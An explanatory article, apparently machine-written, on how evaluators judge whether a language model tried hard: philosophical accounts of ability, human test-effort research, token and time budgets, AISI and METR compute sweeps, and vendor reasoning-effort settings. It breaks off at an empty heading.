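# Reasoning effort and test-time compute as measures of how hard a language model tries

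## What it means to say that a model tried hard

Reasoning effort is the amount of work a language model puts into a task. Test-time compute is the computation the model uses while it works, as opposed to the computation used to train it. People who build and test models treat both as signs of how hard a model is trying. These signs matter most when a model fails, because a failure can have several causes and scores zero whatever the cause.

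Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hard problem in number theory and allows it about 4,000 words of working. The model stops after 3,000 and gives a wrong answer. It may have lacked the ability, because it didn't know the method the problem needs and would have failed at any length. It may have lacked the opportunity, because the method takes 10,000 words and the model took a shortcut to fit the limit. Or it may have put in too little effort, skipping a check that it had room for and that would have caught its mistake. An evaluator who confuses these cases may report that a model cannot do something it would do with a larger allowance, which is a serious mistake if the task is designing a toxic molecule.

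### Tokens, reasoning and test-time compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. To write one token, the model runs the text so far through its network and scores every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, which is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter (adjustable number) that the network uses, and somewhat more as the text grows. The number of tokens is therefore a fair first measure of how much computation a given model does, but a poor way to compare models, since a large network does far more arithmetic per token than a small one.

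A single cycle can perform only a limited number of sequential calculation steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result, later cycles can read it and build on it, which is why writing out its work helps a model. The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought, also called its reasoning. A reasoning model is one trained to write a chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It might open a file, run a command, read the result and choose its next step, over hundreds of turns.

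A longer chain of thought is serial compute, because each token depends on the ones before it. Parallel compute means several separate attempts at the same problem, followed by a vote among the answers or a check that picks one out. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then with $p = 0.2$ it has about an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, although something still has to recognise the right answer among the ten. With $p = 0$, the chance stays at zero however many attempts it gets. Serial compute can raise $p$ itself, because the model reasons for longer within an attempt. People use "trying harder" to mean both thinking for longer and having another go, but the evaluator normally decides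 how many attempts a model gets. Extra attempts therefore give the model more opportunity and reveal little about its effort.

### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers have long explained ability in terms of trying. According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. (Moore wrote "choose"; later philosophers settled on "try", which assumes less about what goes on in the mind before an action.) One attraction of the analysis is that a pianist who doesn't try to play Chopin hasn't shown that she can't.

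Suppose an excellent swimmer is tied to a chair beside a lake where a child is drowning. She still knows how to swim, but she cannot swim to the child now. Philosophers would say that she has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability, and many of them hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to use it. J. L. Austin pointed out in 1956 that the word "can" may express the ability, the opportunity, or both, so the grammar of a claim does not settle which one the speaker means. The distinction matters because the swimmer needs someone to cut the ropes, whereas a person who never learned to swim needs lessons. When an evaluator cuts off a model's run after 500 tokens, the model is in the swimmer's position, and its failure is weak evidence about what it can do in general.

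The conditional analysis has a well-known difficulty. In 1968, Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he tried to take one from the bowl, he would succeed, but his aversion prevents him from trying. The conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to say he is able to take one. There is a close parallel among language models.

### A test for whether a model is trying

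Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They argue against a simpler view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do something if there are some conditions under which it reliably does it. On that view, success by coincidence would count as a capability. A man who has memorised which of a hundred vases are Ming and which are forgeries will sort those hundred without error, but this is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. The same is true of a model that saw the test questions in its training data.

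Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which the following holds reliably across problems of that kind: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task. Background conditions are everything around the network, such as the wording of the prompt and the sampling procedure. A token limit or an effort setting would also count. Harding and Sharadin call the if-clause "trying" for convenience, and say it doesn't matter whether the name is apt. Trying in this sense doesn't require will or a feeling of strain.

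One proposed test of what an output is directed at involves changing the input in two ways. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, because that change is relevant to addition. Its answer should still be 57 when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34", because that change is irrelevant. An output that passes both parts of the test counts as directed at addition.

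One prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so the output fails the first half. Another prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and the model happens to produce 57. A harmless rewording would probably change the number, so this output fails the second half. In each case some other activity explains the output better, and that explanation leads to its own predictions. If the model is repeating the number in its instructions, replacing the 57 there with 61 should change the answer to 61.

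A model can pass the test with a wrong answer. If it gives 67 for 23 + 34 however the question is worded, and 68 for 24 + 34, it is trying to add and getting it wrong. Only failures of this sort count against the ability, which is why the definition is useful for interpreting failures. To apply it, Harding and Sharadin propose running many problems under several sets of background conditions, discarding outputs that were not directed at the task, and checking whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. They warn that the result is poor evidence if only a narrow range of problems remains.

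Harding and Sharadin list several limits of the test. It requires some changes that are clearly irrelevant, and for a task like translation almost any change of wording changes the task. No behavioural test can distinguish two aims that would produce the same outputs everywhere, and they accept that settling some cases may require looking inside the model. They also face a version of the problem of Lehrer's man, in which developers train a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt ever gets it to try to produce any. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although one would hesitate to call the model able to do it. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value here. If it does, they can follow other philosophers and also require that some action be practically available to the model and typically bring about the result. They suggest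 that an action is available to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it.

### From trying to effort

In this sense, a model either tries or doesn't, but effort comes in degrees, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose a model is asked to compute 4,817 × 3,926 in two separate runs. In the first, it writes out the partial products and gets the correct answer, 18,911,542. In the second, it immediately answers 18,914,242, which has only the fifth and sixth digits wrong. If the quick answer stays the same when the question is reworded and changes when a digit of either factor changes, it passes both halves of the test, and the model was trying to multiply in both runs. But it did less in the second run than the first run shows it could do.

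Effort is how much a model puts into a task it is trying to do, relative to how much it could put in. Most of the practical difficulty is in determining the second amount. An evaluator can count the tokens the model wrote, but she has to find out by other means how much the model could have put in, and without knowing that she can't tell from the count how hard it tried.

Research on people does not provide a settled definition of effort. Massin (2017), in *Towards a definition of efforts*, observes that psychologists, economists and philosophers all use the concept but rarely define it. He considers two of the conceptions in the literature promising: effort as using up a resource, and effort as exerting a force. He prefers the second, and in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, Massin (2024) defines making an effort as exerting a force in order to make an object move or stay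 at rest. This definition separates effort from success, because someone who pushes a stuck car has made an effort even if the car doesn't move. Massin also takes up a puzzle the definition leaves, which is that the difficulty of an effort does not always follow the size of the force, since a weight that one person lifts easily may be close to another's limit.

The resource conception of effort is easier to apply to a language model, since a model doesn't push on anything but does use tokens, which can count as the resource. The puzzle about difficulty still applies, because two thousand tokens may be a small part of what one model could usefully use on a problem and nearly all of what another could. Mental effort in people is no better defined. *The "Effort Elephant" in the Room*, a review in a psychology journal, describes the definitions in use as "often imprecise and sometimes diametrically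 opposed".

### The same problem in human testing

Examiners have faced this problem for a long time, above all with tests that carry no consequences for the people who sit them. One solution uses the clock. A computer-based test can log how many seconds each person spends on each question, and in 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong built a measure on these logs, which they called response-time effort. For every question $i$ the examiner sets a threshold $T_i$, a time too short for anyone to have read the question and thought about it. An answer that arrives sooner counts as a rapid guess. An answer that takes at least $T_i$ counts as solution behaviour. A person's response-time effort on a test of $k$ questions is the share that show solution behaviour:

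$$\text{RTE} = \frac{\text{number of questions with response time} \ge T_i}{k}.$$

Someone who rushes through 6 questions out of 40 scores 34/40, or 0.85. The simplest threshold for rushing is one fixed time for the whole test, but some questions take longer to read than others. The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each question by inspecting its distribution of response times.

The measure scores each question yes or no, then averages the scores into a number between 0 and 1. It detects people who did not engage with a question at all, but above the threshold it does not distinguish forty seconds of hard thought from forty seconds of looking out of the window. Its scope is also narrow. Wise and Gao (2017) note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that it is meant for questions with a fixed choice of answers that the person must answer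 before moving on.

A fast answer can also have causes other than low effort. Rapid guesses bunched at the end of a high-stakes test are probably due to a lack of opportunity, because time was running out. Rapid guesses scattered through a low-stakes test look more like disengagement. Lack of ability can produce fast answers too, because a student who cannot do a question has good reason to guess and move on.

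*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) raises this last objection against all measures that infer effort from behaviour during a test. The study addressed it by varying the motive at random and holding the rest fixed. Tenth-grade students, 447 at two American high schools and 280 at three in Shanghai, took a 25-minute mathematics test with 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, each American student in the treatment group received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that the experimenters would take back a dollar for every wrong or blank answer. Treated students in Shanghai received an equivalent sum in renminbi. The control groups took the same test for no money. No student knew about the payment in advance, so it could not affect preparation, and everyone had the same amount of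 time. A difference in scores between the groups would therefore have to come from what students did during the test.

The American students who stood to lose money answered between 1.36 and 1.59 more questions correctly (0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations), depending on the statistical controls. In Shanghai the gain was about a quarter of a question, which Gneezy and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Many students in the American control group stopped answering in the second half of the test. Payment raised the share of those later questions that students attempted by about 10 percentage points, and the share of attempted questions that they got right by about 4 points. The second increase is stronger evidence of effort, because careless guessing would have lowered that share.

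Like other students, American students with low predicted scores attempted more questions when they were paid, but their scores hardly changed. They seem to have tried harder on material they did not know. Scores rose most among students whose predicted scores were close to the American average. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that a similar rise in effort on the real PISA would add 22 to 24 points to the American mathematics result, enough to move the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 ranking, though they caution that the effect might not carry over in full.

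The experimenters took the flat result in Shanghai as a sign that students there were already working near their limit. That is plausible, but the money may also have failed to motivate anyone, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The experimenters returned to Shanghai in 2018, and the trial's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), in *Measuring Success in Education*, lists a final total of 656 students at four schools there. With this larger sample, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) report the same contrast between the countries.

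Other evidence on paying people to try is weaker than it looked a few years ago. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and concluded that payment raises intelligence-test scores by 0.64 standard deviations. Their data included a 1978 paper by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, whom a federal investigation later found to have fabricated results. The team withdrew its study in 2025 (Retraction Watch, *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report*, 2025). Without the suspect data, and with a correction for publication bias, the estimate falls to 0.16, and its confidence interval includes zero.

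Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough*, argues that effort does not raise such scores at all. In one of his experiments, 500 adults took a paper-folding test with ten items in three minutes. Half of them were then told they would earn £2 if they did better on a second version. The bonus raised the effort that people said they would make, but this increase in effort had no measurable effect on their scores.

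Bates asked people about their effort before the test because ratings given afterwards appear to be a poor measure of it. In a preliminary study of 393 adults, people's ratings of their own effort correlated with their scores at 0.24 when they gave the ratings after the test, and at only 0.03 when they gave them before. People who feel they have done well seem to conclude that they must have tried hard.

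Bates's results do not rule out an effect. People who intend to work hard don't always do so, and three minutes leave little time to do more. The two experiments may not conflict. Bates recruited volunteers from a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they may already have been trying, whereas many of the American students had stopped answering halfway through. How much a score rises with effort depends on how much effort was missing and whether there is time to do more.

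## Choosing a token or time budget and telling when it was too small

Before a run starts, the evaluator sets a budget, which is the most tokens, turns or time the run may use. A hard budget ends the run when the model reaches it. An advisory budget is only a figure in the instructions, and the model can exceed it. If a hard budget is too small, it stops a capable model before it can finish the task, and the score looks the same as if the model had lacked the ability.

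### The limits on a run

Most evaluations set several limits at once, and any of them can end or spoil a run. The first step is to list them all.

| Limit | What it restricts | How it can cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per call | What the model writes in one response, often including its reasoning | The response breaks off before the answer |
| Total tokens | What the model reads and writes over the whole run, or only what it writes | A long task ends halfway |
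| Turns | The number of calls to the model | A model that works in small steps runs out first |
| Clock time | Seconds from start to finish | Slow servers or slow commands use up the time |
| Context window | The text the model can read at once | Early findings drop out of view |
| Submissions | The answers a model may hand in | A slip the model could have corrected becomes final |

People easily confuse the first two limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes evaluation software whose guide, *Setting Limits*, describes them as separate settings. A large total budget does not help if every response is cut off early. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gives an example in which six small reasoning models bid in auctions. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, five of the models hit the cap in 46 to 87 percent of their decisions in one set of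 auctions. With 4,096 tokens, the models that were rerun almost always stopped by themselves, and the one that hit the cap most often did so in 6.8 percent of decisions.

The lengths of successful responses are a poor guide to setting a cap when hitting the cap ends the episode, because responses that needed more tokens are missing from the successes. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 99 percent of the responses in successful episodes took 476 tokens or fewer, but a response that needed 2,000 could not have been among them. The benchmark's designers recognised that the cap was tight for models whose reasoning counts against it, and tested caps up to sixteen times as large. The cap-hit rate is a better guide. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) computes it by taking the share of steps in each run that reach the cap and averaging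 over runs. It also shows how an evaluator who already has runs with a loose cap can count the steps a tighter one would have cut short.

Total tokens can also make a budget look larger than it is. An agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 turns the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 5 million. A budget of 5 million total tokens may therefore contain only a few tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Servers can store and reuse much of the repeated reading, which is why *ProofCoder* (2026), a study of agents that prove software correct, set its main limit at 200,000 tokens of fresh text. It also set two looser limits, 5 million total tokens and 30 minutes, which stopped occasional runaway attempts.

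The evaluator should record why each run ended, including which limit stopped it, if any. A run that ends because its budget ran out is a truncation, while one that ends because the model answered, declared the task done or gave up is a voluntary stop. The score alone doesn't show this distinction. In AISI's software, for example, a run that hits a limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage several jobs at once, logs the reason for ending separately from the score.

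### AISI's budget sweep

A truncation shows that the budget ran out, but it doesn't show whether more would have helped. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at AISI by giving models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The main suite covered three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The models took five benchmarks:

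- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, with 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 questions from many academic fields
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations

Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million total tokens, depending on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models. One was a suite of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, where an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string, with a limit of 50 million tokens each. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

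Budgets of this size exceed any of the models' context windows, so when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote (context compaction). Models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other only that it had been received. To stop fruitless loops, the software ended the run once a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

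The models ran at high effort settings, but each call allowed only 16,000 tokens of reasoning, even when a model had 10 million tokens in total. McFadyen and colleagues chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. It is unclear whether 16,000 is also the best limit for research mathematics.

### The success curve and its slope

The study turns each run into a step. Suppose run $i$ earns a final score $s_i$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise) and first earns it after $\kappa_i$ tokens. Its score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

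$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } t \ge \kappa_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Averaging over all $N$ runs gives the success curve, $y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t)$. If a run finds the answer after 3 million tokens, it counts as a failure at every budget below that and a success at every budget above. One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget.

The curve cannot fall, because any correct submission counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. It therefore shows the best answer a model reached within a budget, which may be better than the final answer it would have given. On HealthBench, models often did get worse after a good answer.

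To see whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compute its slope at the cap, the largest budget in the test:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.301, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If a model solves 60 percent of tasks within 5 million tokens and 63 percent within 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. If the trend continues, which is not guaranteed, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens would add roughly another 10 points.

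The study counts a curve as having plateaued if its slope is below 1 point, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. That threshold is very small given the number of runs. Under each feedback condition, each model has five runs on each of the 12 FrontierMath tasks, or 60 runs. A single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5, so one lucky run can change whether the curve counts as having plateaued. With 100 tasks, two late successes are enough to change the result.

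### What the larger budgets added

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues looked up the typical budget in published evaluations and measured how much the score rose beyond it. Some of these evaluations limit time or turns, so the researchers converted those limits into approximate token counts, and they used the upper end where practice varied. The last column below divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, to put the benchmarks on a common scale.

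| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Mean gain and spread (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
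| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on the first two benchmarks are almost as large as the gains. Some models gained little and others far more, so the average of 12 points describes few of them well. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't.

TerminalBench's 1.3-point gain is large given that its expanded budget is less than one and a half times the top of the typical range. All six models were also still improving at 10 million tokens. The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. An evaluator at the low end of the typical range would have missed most of that gain.

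### Why small budgets understate newer models most

Newer models seem to lose less from a tight budget than older ones. On all the benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared generations, newer models tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets, and on four of six they used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Most of their advantage came from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably.

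Harder tasks tend to need more tokens from any model. AISI compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on each of nearly 300 software and cybersecurity tasks, and found that the tokens required rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This has little effect on an older model's results, because it would have failed those tasks anyway, but it makes a newer model fail tasks it could have completed with more tokens.

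The effect is large when researchers use such scores to track progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' horizon at 80 percent success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, so the small budget understated both the best models' ability and the rate of progress. AISI has tested the relation only in software and cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues found little link on HealthBench between a model's release date and its score at the largest budget.

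### What a plateau can mean

If the score is still rising with budget at the cap, it is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the score levels off, the model may have reached its limit, but the test's rules or a model that stops using its budget can also cause this.

Some plateaus probably are limits of ability. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped progressing early, even with more tokens. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, also plateaued, but with few steps left.

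Other plateaus depend on how the test lets a model spend its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 42 percent with the single run to 61 percent with ten, so the models could still reach more answers after long single runs had levelled off. On HealthBench it rose from 50 to 78 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the automatic grading was noisy and ten attempts give ten chances of a lucky grade. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise averages out, but that applies to an average score, not to the best of ten.

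A low score can also result from too short a time limit. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes training tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. The agent scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, though the two sets of runs also differed in some smaller ways. The agent has to run the other model on its tasks to find out how hard they are, then adjust them, which takes time however well it reasons.

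A success curve can also level off because the model stopped working before it ran out of tokens. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and none came close to using its 10 million tokens. So although the gain of 0.3 points is good evidence of what these models do with a bigger budget, it is weak evidence of what 10 million tokens of work on a medical question would achieve. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34 percent of the runs without feedback used the whole budget. A plot of success against tokens should therefore also show the share of runs still going at each number of tokens.

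Rerunning the truncated runs without a cut-off is a more direct check. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their skill at a task into a cheap, reusable product. The budget ended 21 of 60 runs. The researchers repeated all 21 with the budget still in the instructions but not enforced. Some agents did substantially better, so the budget had been part of the problem for them, but the overall shortfall remained. In the other 39 runs, the agents had stopped voluntarily, which a later section discusses, so removing the cut-off would not have changed those runs.

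### METR's approach

The research organisation METR tries to set a budget large enough that it doesn't limit a model's performance. In its original paper on time horizons, quoted in a 2026 METR note, it gave models "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate". According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times up to a token and time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

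For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because its set-up used more tokens per action with this model. Gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, and METR concluded that a still larger budget was unlikely to help. By contrast, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of its cybersecurity tasks only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. Both results may be right, since they concern different tasks and models, and AISI notes that its finding may not carry over to all software work.

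METR's curves for some models also show a small jump at the end. When tokens run low, the software reminds the model to submit, and some models then submit work they already had. The reminder causes this jump, so doubling the budget would presumably only have delayed it. An evaluator who computed a slope across the jump would wrongly conclude that the model needed more tokens.

METR's 2026 note treats a score as a function $s(x)$ of the resources used, $x$, which may be money, tokens or time. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed $x$, which is enough if the curve flattens early, or at a "practical plateau", where using more resources brings little improvement. But some curves never flatten. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, though each tenfold increase eventually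 added less than the one before. For such curves, METR suggests reporting the rate of return itself.

The note also raises a problem for any curve drawn from single long runs, including AISI's. A person who expects to work for a week plans differently from one who has a day, so the first day of a week-long project doesn't show what someone with only a day would have done. A model that knows its budget may adapt in the same way. If it does, its score 1 million tokens into a 10-million-token run understates what it would score if it knew it had only 1 million. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, and says it is unclear how large the effect is in practice.

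### Settling on a figure

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is lowest at an intermediate budget, because very small budgets produce few successes and very large ones waste money on runs that have already gone wrong.

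The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone deciding whether an agent is worth using, but it can be too low for someone asking what the agent could do. Suppose 100 runs with a small budget cost $1 each and 5 succeed, while 100 runs with a large budget cost $10 each and 30 succeed. Each success costs $20 with the small budget and about $33 with the large one, but an evaluator who chose the small budget would miss 25 successes. If the task is dangerous, the evaluator most needs to see those successes. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose, which it would set by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped changing as the budget grows.

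Readers of published scores often cannot make any of these checks. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks in their study, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards. The token budget was missing from 69 percent of them, the time limit from 77 percent and the limit on turns from 93 percent.

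## Setting the reasoning effort and checking that it took hold

Besides a budget, the evaluator must choose an effort setting, which adjusts how much work a model puts into a response and has levels such as low, medium and high. The budget caps what the model can use, and the effort setting changes how much it tends to use below the cap. Developers mostly use the same names for the levels, but a name stands for different amounts of work in different models.

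### What the settings do

OpenAI describes its setting as guiding the model on how much to think. The available levels depend on the model and can include none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. Within a level, the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. Google's current models have a similar control, whose levels the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* calls "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". With the previous generation of Gemini models, users set a number of tokens instead, but according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, even that was a soft limit.

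Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the Claude models, calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate parameter, max_tokens, is a hard limit on everything the model writes in a response, including its thinking. The two can conflict. For example, a request with max effort and a max_tokens of 4,096 instructs the model to be as thorough as it can, but cuts it off after a few pages. Google's models have both controls, and *Gemini thinking* says that the hard limit does not change how the model allocates its thinking. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return nothing.

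Claude's effort setting affects more than thinking. Anthropic says that at lower levels a model makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one call and starts acting without explaining its plan. With long agent prompts at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. Any of these could make a capable model fail. Anthropic advises users to raise the effort if a model misses instructions or stops before finishing a long job.

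### How a model learns the levels

Users of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, select one of three reasoning levels by putting words such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The network processes these words like any other text. OpenAI trained the models so that a higher level leads to a longer chain of thought on average, but it has not published the reward it used.

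The usual starting point is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the well-known recipe that Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with a further reward for the right format. The reasoning itself earns nothing, so extra length costs the model nothing either. To teach effort levels, a developer can put a price on length and make the price depend on the level. In its simplest form, the training repeats four steps:

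1. Put a level $e$ in the prompt, along with a problem.
2. Let the model attempt the problem several times.
3. Give each attempt the reward $R = c - \lambda_e n$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the length in thousands of tokens, and $\lambda_e$ is the price of a thousand tokens at level $e$.
4. Adjust the network so that the attempts with the higher rewards become more likely when the prompt contains that level.

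Suppose a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time with 2,000 tokens and 80 percent of the time with 10,000. If the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.04 at low effort, the short attempt has an average reward of 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52 and the long one 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, so training favours the short one. If the penalty is 0.005 at high effort, the averages are 0.59 and 0.75, and training favours the long one. On an easy problem, where the extra 8,000 tokens raise the success rate only from 95 to 96 percent, the short attempt has the higher average reward even at high effort, 0.94 compared with 0.91. A model trained in this way should therefore learn to adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem as well as to the effort level.

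*e1* (2025) reports this pattern in models trained to follow an effort value in the prompt. Raising the value increased both token count and accuracy, and the models used more tokens on hard competition mathematics than on easier problems.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the different methods developers use. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, comes closest to the formula above, with a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token. Kimi K3's training penalises runs that exceed a token budget for the problem, counting both reasoning and what the model writes in tool calls. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist models with different length penalties, then trained a single model to reproduce their behaviour. Qwen3 enforces a hard thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning while the model runs, so the limit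 holds even if the model would have continued.

Training with rewards of this kind optimizes for averages across problems, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that a higher effort level will do at least as well as a lower one on each problem.

### Checking that the setting changed something

An evaluator who reports a score "at high effort" needs a manipulation check, a test that the setting changed the model's work. The basic procedure is to run the same tasks at every level the model offers and compare the tokens and tool calls per task. The score cannot serve as the check, because it may stay flat even when the model is working much harder. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared 151 runs on seven benchmarks and found that reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on earlier ones. It helped little on tests of recalled knowledge,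 since thinking for longer does not reliably recover a missing fact.

An evaluator first needs to confirm that two effort levels actually differ. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis agents, notes that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. An evaluator who didn't know this could run the same setting twice and conclude that effort makes no difference. Omitting the setting can cause the same mistake. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5 with high effort requested and with no effort specified. Since high is the model's default, both conditions have the same documented effort, and the comparison cannot show the effect of high effort.

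Even when two effort levels differ, both may involve very little reasoning. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased answers, ran gpt-oss-120b at low and medium effort. The model averaged 24 tokens of reasoning at low and 86 at medium, and the median at low was zero. The setting had an effect, and medium effort reduced the rate of biased answers, but the experiment compared almost no reasoning with a few sentences, so it doesn't show how a long chain of thought would affect bias. On some tasks the levels barely change the length of the reasoning, as the next section discusses.

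High effort levels also need a high token limit, or the evaluator will measure the effect of the limit rather than of the effort. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its top two levels. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests models on 150 tasks from video games, found that going from high to max effort did not consistently improve the accuracy of three open models. It limited each response to 32,768 tokens, so the share of responses that hit the limit at each level matters for interpreting this result. *GTAGym* acknowledges that the runs were also not a controlled comparison.

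An effort level such as "high" can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic says that this is true of Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 because it calibrated their levels differently. It also says that Claude Fable 5 at low effort often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. Defaults also change between models. A request that specifies no effort ran at high on Claude Opus 5 and runs at medium on Opus 5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise retesting after a change of model. For people moving to GPT-5.6 from an older model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends trying the old setting and the one below it. To compare models fairly, the evaluator should therefore plot each model's score against its tokens or cost at every level.

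### Accuracy by level

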